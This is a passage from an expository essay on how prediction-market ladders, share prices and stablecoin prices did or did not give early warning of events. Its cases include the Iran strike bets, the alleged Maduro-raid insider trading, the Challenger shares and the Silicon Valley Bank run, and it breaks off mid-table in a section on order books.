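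Dates read from other ladders were similarly inaccurate. Fan and colleagues looked at prices one day before the news and took the first deadline priced at 0.5 or more as the market's implied date. For the 42 events that had such a deadline, the implied date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and it was within three days of the event in only 11 cases. For eight more events, no deadline reached 0.5.

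### Whether and when

The price of a contract with deadline *d* is a product of two probabilities:

*F*(*d*) = π × *G*(*d*)

Here π is the chance that the event happens by the last deadline on the ladder, and *G*(*d*) is the chance that it happens by *d*, given that it happens by the last deadline. On February 21, π was 0.75 and *G*(February 28) was 0.20/0.75, or 0.27.

Fan and colleagues scored each forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the score splits exactly into one part for whether the event would happen and another for when. With only these three Iran contracts, the ladder gave a 0.75 probability to a strike and, if there was one, a 0.27 probability to the period in which it came. Multiplying these gives 0.20, and log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9. If an event never happens, the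 timing part is zero.

The main reference forecast for judging the timing scores keeps π but spreads it over the remaining days with a constant daily chance. In the Iran example, it gives a strike by February 28 a 3% chance, while traders gave it 20%. That is a gain of 2.7 bits, where one bit means doubling the probability on the true outcome. So the prices on that day held information about the date, although 20% was far below the usual alarm threshold.

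Prices carried 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen, measured against how often such events happen in general. The timing gain, averaged over 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day), was only 0.04 bits, or 13% of the total information. Information about whether the event would happen raised the probability on the true outcome by about 19%, and information about when raised it by about 3%. Even the 3% is uncertain because the ladders come from just 45 separate conflicts, and the interval around the timing gain includes zero.

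Days when π was already at least 0.5 provided 96% of the timing information. When π was below 0.2, prices predicted the date less accurately than an even spread would have. A team waiting to learn the date of an event that still looked unlikely would have done better to ignore the near deadlines.

### Seven-day warnings

Fan and colleagues also tested the ladders as alarms for an event within the next seven days. Such an event followed on 494 ladder-days (3.9%). They compared the interpolated seven-day probability with the price of the first contract to expire at least seven days later, which is the price a visitor to that one market's page would see.

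| Reading, with an alarm at 0.5 | Recall | Precision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 43.5% | 24.1% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% | 0.033 |

The single contract would have raised about 890 alarms, some 675 of them false. The whole ladder would have raised about 210, some 115 of them false, but missed four in five of the days that preceded an event. The single contract raises so many because its deadline may be weeks away, so its price includes the chance of an event after the seven days end. The single contract's Brier score is worse than the 0.038 from forecasting 3.9% every day, although nobody could have known that base rate in advance. The whole ladder scores slightly better than the constant forecast.

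Lowering the ladder's threshold until it catches half of the 494 days reduces its precision to 26.5%, compared with 21.1% for the single contract. Roughly three in four alarms would be false. That is accurate enough to justify a precaution whose burden is less than a quarter of the loss it prevents, such as moving staff out of an embassy, but not one whose burden is half the loss. A machine-learning model trained on the ladders of other conflicts did no better than simple interpolation.

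### How private knowledge reaches a price

An officer who knows the hour of an attack can make money by buying Yes shares, and the purchases push up the price. How far they push it depends on how many other people are trading. Suppose a contract stands at 0.20 and one trader in ten knows whether the attack will happen. The informed traders buy if it will and sell if it won't, while everyone else is equally likely to buy or sell. On average, 55% of trades are then purchases if the attack is coming, and 45% if it is not.

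A market maker who understands this multiplies the odds by 55/45 after each purchase and divides them by the same figure after each sale. One purchase raises the price from 0.20 to 0.23, and the price passes 0.5 once purchases outnumber sales by seven. If only one trader in fifty knows, purchases must outnumber sales by 35. The price therefore reflects a secret more slowly when a larger share of traders are betting on hunches.

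Those people also attract informed traders. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, a study of market size and accuracy, notes that without uninformed traders to profit from, informed trading is less profitable and nobody bothers to collect the information.

An insider who can choose how much to buy will hold back. In a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, the market maker sees only the total of the insider's order, *x*, and everyone else's, *u*, and moves the price in proportion to it:

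Δ*p* = λ (*x* + *u*)

In Kyle's model, each extra share an insider buys raises the price of all the insider's shares. With one round of trading, the most profitable order moves the price, on average, only halfway to what the insider knows the contract is worth. If more outsiders trade, the insider buys more and earns more, but the price still moves only halfway. With many rounds, the insider spreads the purchases out, and the price reflects all of the insider's information only toward the end. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports strong evidence for the model in real prediction markets.

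### The Iran and Maduro bets

The trading before the strike on Iran was the kind that the model describes. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that six newly created Polymarket accounts together earned about $1.2 million on the February 28 contract, buying at prices as low as 0.10. One of them, "Magamyman", made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 0.17, and earned about $553,000. That price was ten cents higher than the day before, but an outsider would still have inferred from it that a strike by that night was unlikely.

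A winning bet is weak evidence of inside knowledge. The New World counted more than 150 accounts that, the day before, had bet at least $1,000 on a strike by the end of Saturday, and few of their owners could have known the plan. Quartz put total trading on the timing of strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader at over $529 million.

Every Polymarket trade is public, so other traders can copy a bet that looks informed. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investigation by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group. When one suspicious account bet on U.S. military action hours before the bombing of Iran, two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Such copying could make the price reflect a secret sooner than the insider would like. The group also found 152 accounts that had placed long-shot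 bets on military markets, with an average win rate of 97.2%. Selection may explain part of that rate, because the group looked for accounts that typically cashed out and disappeared, and accounts with money to cash out have usually won.

The clearest allegation of inside knowledge concerns the U.S. raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, a Justice Department press release of April 23, 2026, announced the indictment of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a U.S. Army soldier. Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke was involved in planning the operation from about December 8 and placed his first bet on December 27. They say he staked about $33,034 in about 13 bets and made about $409,881. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for December 7, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket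 bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that a parallel civil complaint from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleges that Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 shares of the contract on Maduro being removed by the end of January and made over $404,000 on them. Each share paid a dollar, so he must have paid about $32,000, or an average of seven cents a share. If the allegations are true, someone with detailed knowledge of the raid was buying for up to a week, and the price stayed low enough for him to pay that average.

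An insider's profit on each share is the difference between the purchase price and a dollar. Large profits are therefore evidence that the price did not yet reflect the secret and gave everyone else a poor warning. The insider could have improved that warning only by buying until no profit was left.

### Screening every trade

Mitts and Ofir looked for similar behavior across more than 93,000 Polymarket markets between February 2024 and February 2026. They scored each account-market pair on five signals: the bet's size relative to other traders' bets, its size relative to the trader's own usual bets, its profitability, how soon before the event it came, and how one-sided it was. They flagged 210,718 pairs, whose bets won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million in unusual profit. Mitts and Ofir consider that profit figure a lower bound because the screen excludes sales and positions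 under $500.

That is about $680 per flagged pair, so the typical suspect made far less than Magamyman. The 70% win rate is also hard to interpret without the purchase prices, since a trader who buys only at 0.70 should win that often. And because profitability is one of the five signals, the screen favors winners whether or not they had inside information. Mitts and Ofir compared the win rate with results from shuffled data and found it more than 60 standard deviations above chance, but this corrects for the selection only if the shuffled trades went through the same screen. They acknowledge that some of the patterns may be coincidence. Mitts says of insider trading, in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, that "the scope of that problem is open for debate."

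Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) asked more broadly who makes prices accurate. They compared the direction of each account's trades with randomly assigned directions to estimate how much the account would have earned by luck. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that about 3.1% of 1.72 million accounts were skilled, and that 44% of those remained skilled in data not used to select them. These accounts tend to react first to new information, according to The Jerusalem Post. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram calls them the "informed minority" and credits them, rather than the crowd, with the market's accuracy.

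Few of the skilled accounts need to belong to insiders. The skilled group has about 54,000 accounts, whereas Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified 1,950 accounts as candidates for trading on non-public information. A trader who reads a foreign ministry's website faster than everyone else can also move a price in the right direction, but only after the first public report.

A different approach starts from the price instead of the account. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, measures how much of a contract's total movement came before the event became public:

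leakage = (price just before the event − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A contract that opens at 0.20, stands at 0.60 a minute before the event and pays a dollar scores 0.5. But contracts with deadlines lose value as quiet days pass, which can hide a leak. The Iran contract fell from 0.20 a week before the strike to 0.07 a day before. Its score over those six days is (0.07 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or −0.16, as if traders had moved away from the truth. But if the chance of a strike were the same each day, a price of 0.20 with seven days left should have fallen to about 0.03 with one day left. The actual price was four cents higher, so the corrected score is 0.05. A similar correction by Nechepurenko raised the median score for formal regulatory decisions from −0.21 to about zero, but the medians for regulatory announcements and for military and corporate events remained clearly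 negative.

The score is easy to interpret, but Nechepurenko could calculate it for only 88 of 12,708 markets. It stayed stable in only 12 of those when the assumed time of the event was moved slightly. Of 32 markets in publicly documented insider cases, only one qualified for a score. That market was on U.S. approval of Bitcoin funds, and its score was 0.012, which indicates almost no leakage. In 14 others, including the Iran and Venezuela contracts, words such as "strike" and "custody" were too ambiguous to determine when the event occurred.

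### Profits without a warning

Apparent insiders profit from dates, so Fan and colleagues split each trader's profit in the same way as the forecasts. For *q* shares bought at price *p*,

*q* (*y* − *p*) = *q* *G* (*Y* − π) + *q* *Y* (*y* − *G*)

where *y* is 1 if the event happens by the contract's deadline and *Y* is 1 if it happens by the last deadline on the ladder. Someone who bought one February 28 share for $0.20 on February 21 made $0.80. Of that, 0.27 × (1 − 0.75), or about $0.07, came from being right that a strike would happen, and $0.73 came from being right about the date.

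They then tested for skill, again by randomly reversing the direction of trades. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits or losses on at least five ladders, they estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill at timing and almost none had skill at judging whether events would happen. Timing skill lasted, with 22.5% of the accounts selected on the earlier half of the ladders still making significant timing profits on the later half, compared with 9.0% of the rest. The top 1% of accounts with timing profits took 80% of the money.

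Fan and colleagues found that adding traders' recent purchases to a forecast based on current prices did not meaningfully improve it, although the purchases should help to predict events if these traders know dates. They grouped accounts into new ones, the largest 1%, those with timing skill and everyone else, and added each group's net purchases over the previous 24 hours. They judged each forecast by the chance that it scored a ladder-day followed by an event within three days higher than one that was not. This chance fell from 0.935 with prices alone to 0.923 with the purchases added, because the extra data contained more noise than information. New and large accounts bought slightly more before events, but adding their purchases never raised the figure by more than 0.001.

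Insiders could still have made money. The price may already reflect their purchases, so that knowing who bought adds no information. Their purchases may also be hard to distinguish from those of the new accounts that buy on every tense day when no attack follows. The researchers read each ladder once a day, at midnight UTC, so they would usually miss trades made in the last hour or two before a report. Their result therefore rules out a useful signal a day ahead more firmly than one an hour ahead, and an hour of warning might still get people into shelters. However, nobody has shown that a live alarm on new accounts would catch the real cases without also raising many false alarms.

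### The Challenger shares

Private knowledge can also reach a price after a disaster, before the public knows the cause. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 on January 28, 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. Four listed companies had built or serviced the shuttle's main parts. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) collected the four companies' share prices through the day in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*.

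| Change in share price | Morton Thiokol (booster rockets) | Lockheed (ground support) | Martin Marietta (fuel tank) | Rockwell (shuttle and main engines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By noon | trading halted | −5.8% | −3.2% | −5.8% |
| By 12:36 | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| By 13:00 | −7.7% | −4.8% | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Whole day | −11.9% | −2.1% | −3.3% | −2.5% |

(The first three rows measure from the 11:30 price.) The prices do not quite support James Surowiecki's account in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which made the case famous as an example of a market finding the culprit within minutes. At 12:36, nearly an hour after the explosion, Martin Marietta had fallen further than Thiokol, and half an hour later Thiokol's fall was the largest by only one percentage point. By the close, Thiokol had clearly fallen the most. The earlier sign was that sellers of Thiokol so outnumbered buyers that the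 New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in the stock at 11:52. Maloney and Mulherin argue that this halt singled the company out within minutes.

On February 11 the physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that the rubber seals in Thiokol's boosters stiffened in the cold, and in June a presidential commission blamed the seals for the explosion. The shares had thus pointed to the right company two weeks before the public demonstration and more than four months before the official finding. The fall was also about the right size, since Thiokol lost $200 million in market value and Maloney and Mulherin's rough total for its settlements, forfeits and lost profits is close to that.

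John Q (2005), in *Crowds and market caps*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, raised a more mundane explanation. The shuttle program was bound to stop for a while, and Thiokol depended on it most. Maloney and Mulherin had considered this. NASA accounted for 18% of Thiokol's sales and between 9% and 12% of the other companies' sales. Those figures would explain a fall of about 4.5%, not 12%. Blose and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that investors identified Thiokol as the company most likely to suffer, though they say this happened "within days".

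Some people knew about the problem with the seals. Thiokol's engineers had recommended postponing the launch because of the cold, and three months earlier the company had asked a meeting of automotive engineers for help with the seals. But Maloney and Mulherin could not find the informed traders or any large trading profits, and much of the price change took place while trading was suspended. One commenter on John Q's post quoted a pseudonymous writer on another web forum, who remembered online discussions blaming the seals within about 20 minutes. Another searched an archive of such discussions for those days and found no mention of the seals. A third pointed out that anyone might suspect the biggest rockets after a fiery explosion.

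The breakup of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 allowed a rough test of that suspicion. Shares in Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned Thiokol, fell about 11.7%, almost exactly as much as Thiokol's had in 1986, while Lockheed Martin's fell about 3%. The cause turned out to be insulating foam from the fuel tank, which a Lockheed Martin unit had made, so share prices had pointed to the wrong company this time. Surowiecki, replying on the same blog, agreed that the market had made "the absolutely wrong call" and attributed it to traders following past experience. Engineers had worried about the foam, too, but they were less certain than Thiokol's engineers had been about the seals.

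## Bank runs: prices that can change the outcome

A fall in a bank's share price can affect the bank, because depositors may take it as a reason to withdraw their money and officials as a reason to step in. The price may then help to cause the failure it seems to predict, or help to prevent it. Morton Thiokol's shares could not have affected the shuttle in this way, because they fell after it had exploded. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 is a good case for studying how prices affect a bank run, because researchers have since traced share prices, short selling and payments between banks through the days of the run.

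### From the announcement to the guarantee

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. At the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. SVB's unrecognized losses on such bonds exceeded $15 billion, as Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2024) note in *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run*.

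The timeline below combines these two accounts with *Pricing Tail Risks* (Seay and Kimble, 2025) and *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 8, evening | SVB announces that it has sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and plans to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares |
| Thursday, March 9 | Depositors withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the shares fall more than 60% by the close |
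| Thursday night to Friday morning | SVB tells supervisors that it expects to lose more than $100 billion on Friday |
| Friday, March 10, 11:39 | Bloomberg carries the news that regulators have closed the bank |
| Sunday, March 12, 18:15 | The government guarantees all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which also failed that weekend |

Thursday's final share price came almost 20 hours before the news that the bank had been closed. But it followed the bank's own announcement, so it helped people interpret news that was already public. It was also hard to turn into a probability of failure, because the bank had just taken a loss and planned to issue new shares, so nobody knew what existing shares would be worth if the bank survived.

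### Who knew first

Supervisors had the earliest detailed knowledge of Silicon Valley Bank's problems. Saphir (2023), in *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors*, reports that a team of 20 examiners took over the bank's supervision in the second half of 2021 and soon began to point out problems internally. None of their findings became public until after the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concedes that supervisors did not appreciate how serious the bank's deficiencies were. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reports that the Fed hired an outside reviewer in March 2026 to examine the failure again.

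Investors could have worked out much of the danger from public filings. Seay and Kimble calculate that SVB's cash, plus the bonds it could sell without breaching its capital requirement, covered only about 22% of the funding that could leave quickly. Some short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back at a lower price, did bet against the bank, and their positions grew from April 2022, about when the losses on its bonds began to mount. But on March 1, 2023, those positions amounted to only about 5% of SVB's tradable shares, compared with an average of 4.65% across all stocks, according to figures cited in *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and colleagues, 2024).

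Only one of the 24 analysts who covered SVB on March 1 recommended selling the shares, while twelve recommended buying and eleven holding. The share price had fallen a long way since November 2021 but was fairly stable until the announcement. Like traders on Polymarket's Iran contracts, the early short sellers were right about the danger but could not predict when it would come. Anyone who bet against SVB in April 2022 waited eleven months for the run.

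Depositors may have been slightly ahead of shareholders once the run began. A paper by Cookson and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), found that the intensity of Twitter conversation about a bank predicted losses on its shares hour by hour. Negative tweets also had stronger immediate effects when they came from the start-up community, whose members were likely depositors. Some of the information in Thursday's share price therefore probably came from depositors withdrawing their money.

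### What bank shares had priced in

SVB's uninsured deposits and bond losses were more dangerous together than either would have been alone. Suppose a bank has $90 of deposits and $10 of capital, and bonds it bought for $50 would now sell for $38. If the deposits are insured, few depositors have a reason to leave, and the bank can wait for the bonds to pay back in full. If the deposits are uninsured but the bonds have kept their value, the bank can sell them to pay whoever leaves. But if the deposits are uninsured and the bonds have lost value, a run forces the bank to sell the bonds at a $12 loss, which is more than its capital.

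Seay and Kimble tested whether investors had noticed this combination at other banks. They took 297 listed banks, leaving out those that failed and the eight largest, and measured each one's return relative to an index of regional banks from March 3 to March 8, just before SVB's announcement. Banks with above-average uninsured deposits did worse than others, as did banks whose capital would fall below 7% if they recognized the losses on their bonds and loans. But banks with both problems showed no additional fall until March 9 and 10. Seay and Kimble conclude that the market may have mispriced the risk of a run, although the data were public.

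However, four trading days is a short test, and investors may have understood the combination but thought a run very unlikely. Even a tenfold increase in a small risk would have been hard to see in share prices, as with the stock index in early 2020.

Choi and colleagues looked further back and found that the banks whose shares fell most after SVB's failure had also done worse over the previous year. Investors seemed to have allowed for uninsured deposits and low cash, but not for unrecognized losses on bonds. Seay and Kimble did find that unrecognized losses had lowered share prices, perhaps because they included losses on loans and measured total losses against each bank's capital. Both results suggest that investors had not priced in a run that would force banks to realize these losses.

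In the latest version of their study, New York Fed economists Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar (2025) studied when investors began to pay attention, using data on 282 listed banks. For each day, they calculated the share return of banks with many uninsured deposits minus that of banks with few. They estimated each bank's "beta", which measures how strongly its shares moved with this difference. With a beta of 0.5, a bank's shares should fall an extra 2% on a day when banks with many uninsured deposits do 4% worse than banks with few. A second beta measured sensitivity to unrecognized losses in the same way.

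On average, both betas were indistinguishable from zero in January and February 2023 and clearly positive between March 1 and May 5. The increase was significant at fewer than a third of the banks, and balance sheets were poor predictors of which ones. News coverage mattered more. When journalists wrote more about a bank during the run, its shares moved more closely with those of risky banks, and this effect made up at least half of the overall beta. In *Reading the Panic* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), the same economists say the articles may have reflected risks missing from balance sheets, or investors may have overreacted to the coverage.

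Their "run" period begins a week before SVB's announcement, so the averages cannot show whether investors became alert before the run or because of it. An earlier draft, by Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and colleagues (2024), reported that most of the increase came in that first week of March, mainly at large banks and at banks that rating agencies later downgraded. This may have been a real early signal, but the estimate comes from windows of only ten days. The first version of the study dated the run from March 13 and instead emphasized a rating agency's warning that day. An official watching prices in early March would also have had trouble seeing a rise in beta, which shows only that a share is moving with those of riskier banks, not that it has fallen.

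### Do falling shares cause withdrawals?

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, suggested in May 2023 that some people were betting against banks and then tweeting about them. In a Cleveland Fed study, *Short Selling and Bank Deposit Flows*, Carey and Healy (2024) looked for three ways such bets could drain deposits. Depositors might react to the volume of short selling, to damaging information that short sellers release, or to a lower share price.

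The study used confidential weekly deposits at 134 listed banks from January 2021 to September 2023. It found no sign that more short selling led to larger outflows, even at banks with many uninsured deposits and large losses. A search of news stories found only two cases of a short seller publishing criticism of a bank, and total deposits at both banks rose that quarter. Falling share prices did predict outflows, but a 20% fall predicted a loss of only about 0.6% of deposits.

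That estimate is weak evidence about a day like March 9. The sample includes only banks that reported throughout the period, so it leaves out the three that failed that spring. The estimate also averages over almost three years, most of them calm, and uses deposits measured only on Wednesdays, so a strong reaction on two or three days would barely affect it.

Cipriani and colleagues had confidential records of transfers between more than 600 banks, so they could study individual days. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow in one day exceeded the normal level by more than five standard deviations. They found 22 runs between March 9 and March 14, although only two of the banks involved failed. Share returns had no relation to outflows on ordinary days, but on March 9, 10 and 13 they explained between 23% and 42% of the variation in outflows. On March 13, a 20% fall in a bank's shares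 was associated with an outflow five standard deviations larger than usual, which is about the threshold for a run.

Share prices were too loosely related to runs to be a good alarm. Thirty banks lost more than 20% of their share value over the four days, and nine of them had runs. Another nine listed banks had runs without a fall that large. An alarm set at 20% would therefore have had a recall of 50% and a precision of 30%. It would also have given no lead time, because the falls and the runs happened over the same days. On March 14 share prices recovered while depositors continued to leave.

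These figures also don't show that share prices caused the withdrawals. Bad news could have driven both, or traders could have learned about the withdrawals. The timing on Friday points to news as the cause. SVB's closure was reported at 11:39, and banks with runs that day sent about 90% of their payments by value after noon, 28 percentage points more than usual. *Keep Calm and Bank On*, by Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues, gives more direct evidence from an experiment, in which telling some households about SVB's collapse made them more likely to withdraw deposits. But in the payment records, a few very large depositors drove the runs, and small depositors moved little money.

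Runs hit 7.5% of listed banks but only 1% of unlisted ones, which is the best evidence that public signals coordinate depositors. Controlling for size, capital, cash and the type of deposits barely changed the gap. But the gap can't be attributed to share prices alone, because listed banks also get more press coverage and publish more information.

### Ten traders and $2,000

Polymarket listed a contract on whether SVB would fail by March 17. It drew ten traders and about $2,000 in volume, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. Its opening date is uncertain. The rules describe the failure as a future event and say that a sale of the bank would not count, so someone probably wrote them before the closure became public. Interest in an SVB contract was presumably low before Wednesday's announcement, so the contract probably opened less than two days before the closure.

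In the 25 trades that Struct lists, Yes sold for between $0.80 and $0.99. The list doesn't give exact times, so a price of $0.80 could have been a valuable warning on Thursday night or a stale quote on Friday afternoon. The stakes were also too small to attract much research. One of the larger trades was for 100 shares at $0.80, so the buyer stood to gain $20.

A second contract asked whether uninsured depositors would get their money back by June 30. It drew 49 traders and about $49,000, according to Struct. Its rules mention SVB's closure, so it opened after the failure and could not have warned of it. It could still have helped a company that had deposits at SVB and wages to pay. But government help also counted as Yes, and the guarantee came about 55 hours after the closure, so the price had little time to be useful.

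### USDC, the price that stayed open

The U.S. stock market was closed from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, but trading continued in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold a constant value). Its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem each token for a dollar and holds reserves for that purpose. Late on Friday, Circle disclosed that about $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at SVB. By Saturday morning USDC had fallen to about $0.88. It recovered part of the loss after Circle promised to cover any shortfall, and was close to a dollar again on Monday, after the government's guarantee.

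The market reacted within hours to news that stock investors could not trade on until Monday, but an official who read the discount as a forecast of depositors' losses would have been too pessimistic. SVB held about 8% of the reserves, so even if all of that money had been lost, each token would still have had about $0.92 behind it. A price of $0.88 implies a loss of about 145% of the money at SVB, which is impossible. The rest of the fall must have come from other causes, such as doubts about Circle's other banks, the difficulty of redeeming tokens while banks were closed, or holders selling because others were selling.

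Polymarket's contracts on SVB's failure paid out in USDC, which had lost value because of that failure. On Saturday morning, a Yes share quoted at 0.98 USDC was worth about $0.86.

### How a visible price can start a run

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with equal balances and can raise enough cash by tomorrow to pay 60 of them. If more than 60 ask for their money, it fails. Withdrawing costs a depositor $2 in lost interest and trouble, while staying in a bank that fails costs $10, so a depositor should withdraw if the chance of failure is above 20%. The same bank, with the same finances, survives if everyone expects the others to stay, because nobody withdraws, and fails if everyone expects the others to withdraw, because then everyone does.

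The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998, in a model of currency attacks, that this ambiguity can disappear if people have slightly different private information. In the bank example, each depositor has a private estimate of how much cash the bank can find. A depositor whose estimate leaves them undecided doesn't know whether the others are more or less worried, so any number of withdrawals from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. If the bank can pay 60 people, the chance of more than 60 withdrawals is 40%, and the depositor withdraws. They are undecided only when the bank can pay 80, which lowers the chance of failure to 20%. Banks that can pay fewer than 80 therefore fail and stronger ones survive, so expectations no longer decide the outcome independently of the bank's strength.

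A price that everyone can see may bring the ambiguity back. After it falls, even a depositor with a reassuring private estimate may leave, because all the others have seen the same fall and know that everyone else has seen it. In the standard version of the model, where errors follow a bell curve, two outcomes become possible for some banks when

σ(private) > √(2π) × σ(public)²

Here σ is the typical error in estimating the share of depositors that the bank can pay. If private estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, a public signal can be less accurate than that and still bring back the second outcome, as long as it is typically off by less than 20 points.

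Better private information may not rule out two outcomes when the public signal is a market price, as George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006. Traders' private information goes into the price, and in their model the price's error shrinks with the square of the private error. Suppose private estimates are off by 10 points and the price by 24, which is too inaccurate to allow two outcomes. If the error in private estimates falls to 5 points, the price's error falls to 6, while the largest price error that allows two outcomes falls only to 14. The price is now accurate enough that the same bank could either suffer a run or avoid one, even though everyone is better informed.

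A contract on a bank's failure would be an especially clear signal of this kind, because depositors could read its price as the probability of failure, whereas a share price also depends on what the shares would be worth afterward. Polymarket's SVB contract was too obscure to have influenced depositors, but odds that appear in Dow Jones publications reach many more of them.

Still, a visible price can help by exposing a bank that is already insolvent. Such a bank will fail whatever its depositors expect, and closing it sooner usually limits the losses. A high price can also stop a run by reassuring all the depositors at once. Seay and Kimble think the rise in interest rates had made SVB insolvent, and Liberty Street Economics shows that the vulnerabilities of the banks that later failed were visible in public data from early 2022. If SVB's share price had reflected the danger then, the bank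 would have had a year to raise capital instead of the one night it had after its shares fell on March 9.

The other runs of that week hit both weak and viable banks. On average, banks with runs had less capital and cash than others and more uninsured deposits. But of the 602 banks without runs in the payment records, 148 were in the worst tenth on only one of four measures of weakness, and another 37 were on two or more. From March to August, shares of the surviving banks that had runs performed about as well as those of other banks. Emergency lending helped these banks, but their recovery suggests that depositors had fled some viable banks.

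### When officials act on the price

Officials who hope to learn from a price face the opposite problem. If traders expect a low price to bring a rescue, the price may never become low. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analyzed this in 2010. Suppose officials want to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than $50 without help, and a rescue adds $30 to the value of each share. Traders know each bank's condition, but officials see only the price.

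| Value without help | Should officials step in? | Price if traders expect them to do so correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Yes | $60 |
| $40 | Yes | $70 |
| $60 | No | $60 |
| $70 | No | $70 |

A bank in serious trouble might be worth $30 without a rescue and $60 with one. If traders expect a rescue, they pay $60, and an official who sees that price cannot tell the bank from one that needs no help. A rule of rescuing any bank whose price falls below $50 doesn't work either, because no price for the troubled bank is consistent with it. If traders expect a rescue, they pay $60, which is too high to trigger one. If they expect no rescue, they pay $30, which triggers one.

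Bond and colleagues found that officials can still learn from the price if they have good information of their own. A supervisor who has examined the two banks priced at $60 and knows roughly which one is in trouble can work out each bank's exact value from the price. Market prices therefore make supervision more useful but cannot replace it. A separate contract on whether officials will step in could also help distinguish the two banks, if officials respond to it as traders expect.

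How much a price reveals about a bank's risk of failure depends on whom a rescue would protect. The government guaranteed SVB's depositors but not its shareholders, so the prospect of such a guarantee gave investors little reason to hold the shares. A contract on whether depositors would lose money would have been much harder to interpret. If a bank has a 50% chance of failing and traders think the government would protect depositors in nine failures out of ten, the contract should trade at 0.05. An official who saw that price might conclude that the bank was safe and needed no attention, when the price was low only because traders expected officials to act. A contract on harm from an AI emergency would have the same flaw if traders expected someone to intervene in time.

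The Federal Reserve's emergency lending that weekend is a partial example. On March 12 it announced that banks could borrow against their bonds at face value, even though the bonds' market value had fallen. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that banks with large losses on eligible bonds had lower betas afterward. For a bank with larger losses than 90% of the others, the announcement completely offset the risk that investors had attached to those losses. Loans from the Fed's ordinary facility, which lends only against market value, had no such effect. The new loans did reduce the danger, because a bank that could borrow at face value did not have to sell its bonds at a loss. But the bonds were still worth less than the banks had paid for them, and after March 12 bank shares were a weaker guide to which banks would be in trouble without the Fed's help.

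## Flash crashes: vanishing liquidity, false news and deliberate price moves

Bank shares fell in March 2023 because of news about banks, even if traders misjudged some of it. A price can also move because the usual traders have withdrawn, because a false report has spread, or because someone has spent money to move it. An official watching a price in a crisis may have only minutes to tell such moves from those based on real information. In each case, the size of the move depends on the order book.

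### How an order book empties

The order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. For a contract on a bank failure, it might look like this:

| Offers to buy Yes | Offers to sell Yes |
|---|---|
| 400 shares at 0.18 | 500 shares at 0.22 |
| 600 shares at 0.15 | 300 shares at 0.25 |
| 1,000 shares at 0.05 | 200 shares at 0.40 |

The spread is the gap between the two best prices, here four cents. A trader who wants 1,000 Yes shares at once has to accept every offer to sell, for $265 in total. The last of those shares cost $0.40, so a website that displays the latest trade now shows a 40% chance of failure, though the midpoint was $0.20 a minute earlier. The buyer may know something or may just be in a hurry. If other traders still believe $0.20 is right, they will post new offers near it, and how quickly the price falls back depends on how quickly they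 post them.

Market makers supply many of these offers, and they have good reason to withdraw them when something seems to be happening. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that some customers knowing more than the market maker is enough to cause a spread, even if the market maker is indifferent to risk and makes no profit on average.

Suppose the public evidence gives the bank a 20% chance of failing, a share μ of traders know the outcome, and everyone else buys or sells at random. To break even, the market maker must sell at the chance of failure *given that somebody wants to buy*, and buy at the chance given that somebody wants to sell:

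selling price = 0.2 (1 + μ) / (1 − 0.6μ)

buying price = 0.2 (1 − μ) / (1 + 0.6μ)

| Share of traders who know | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread |
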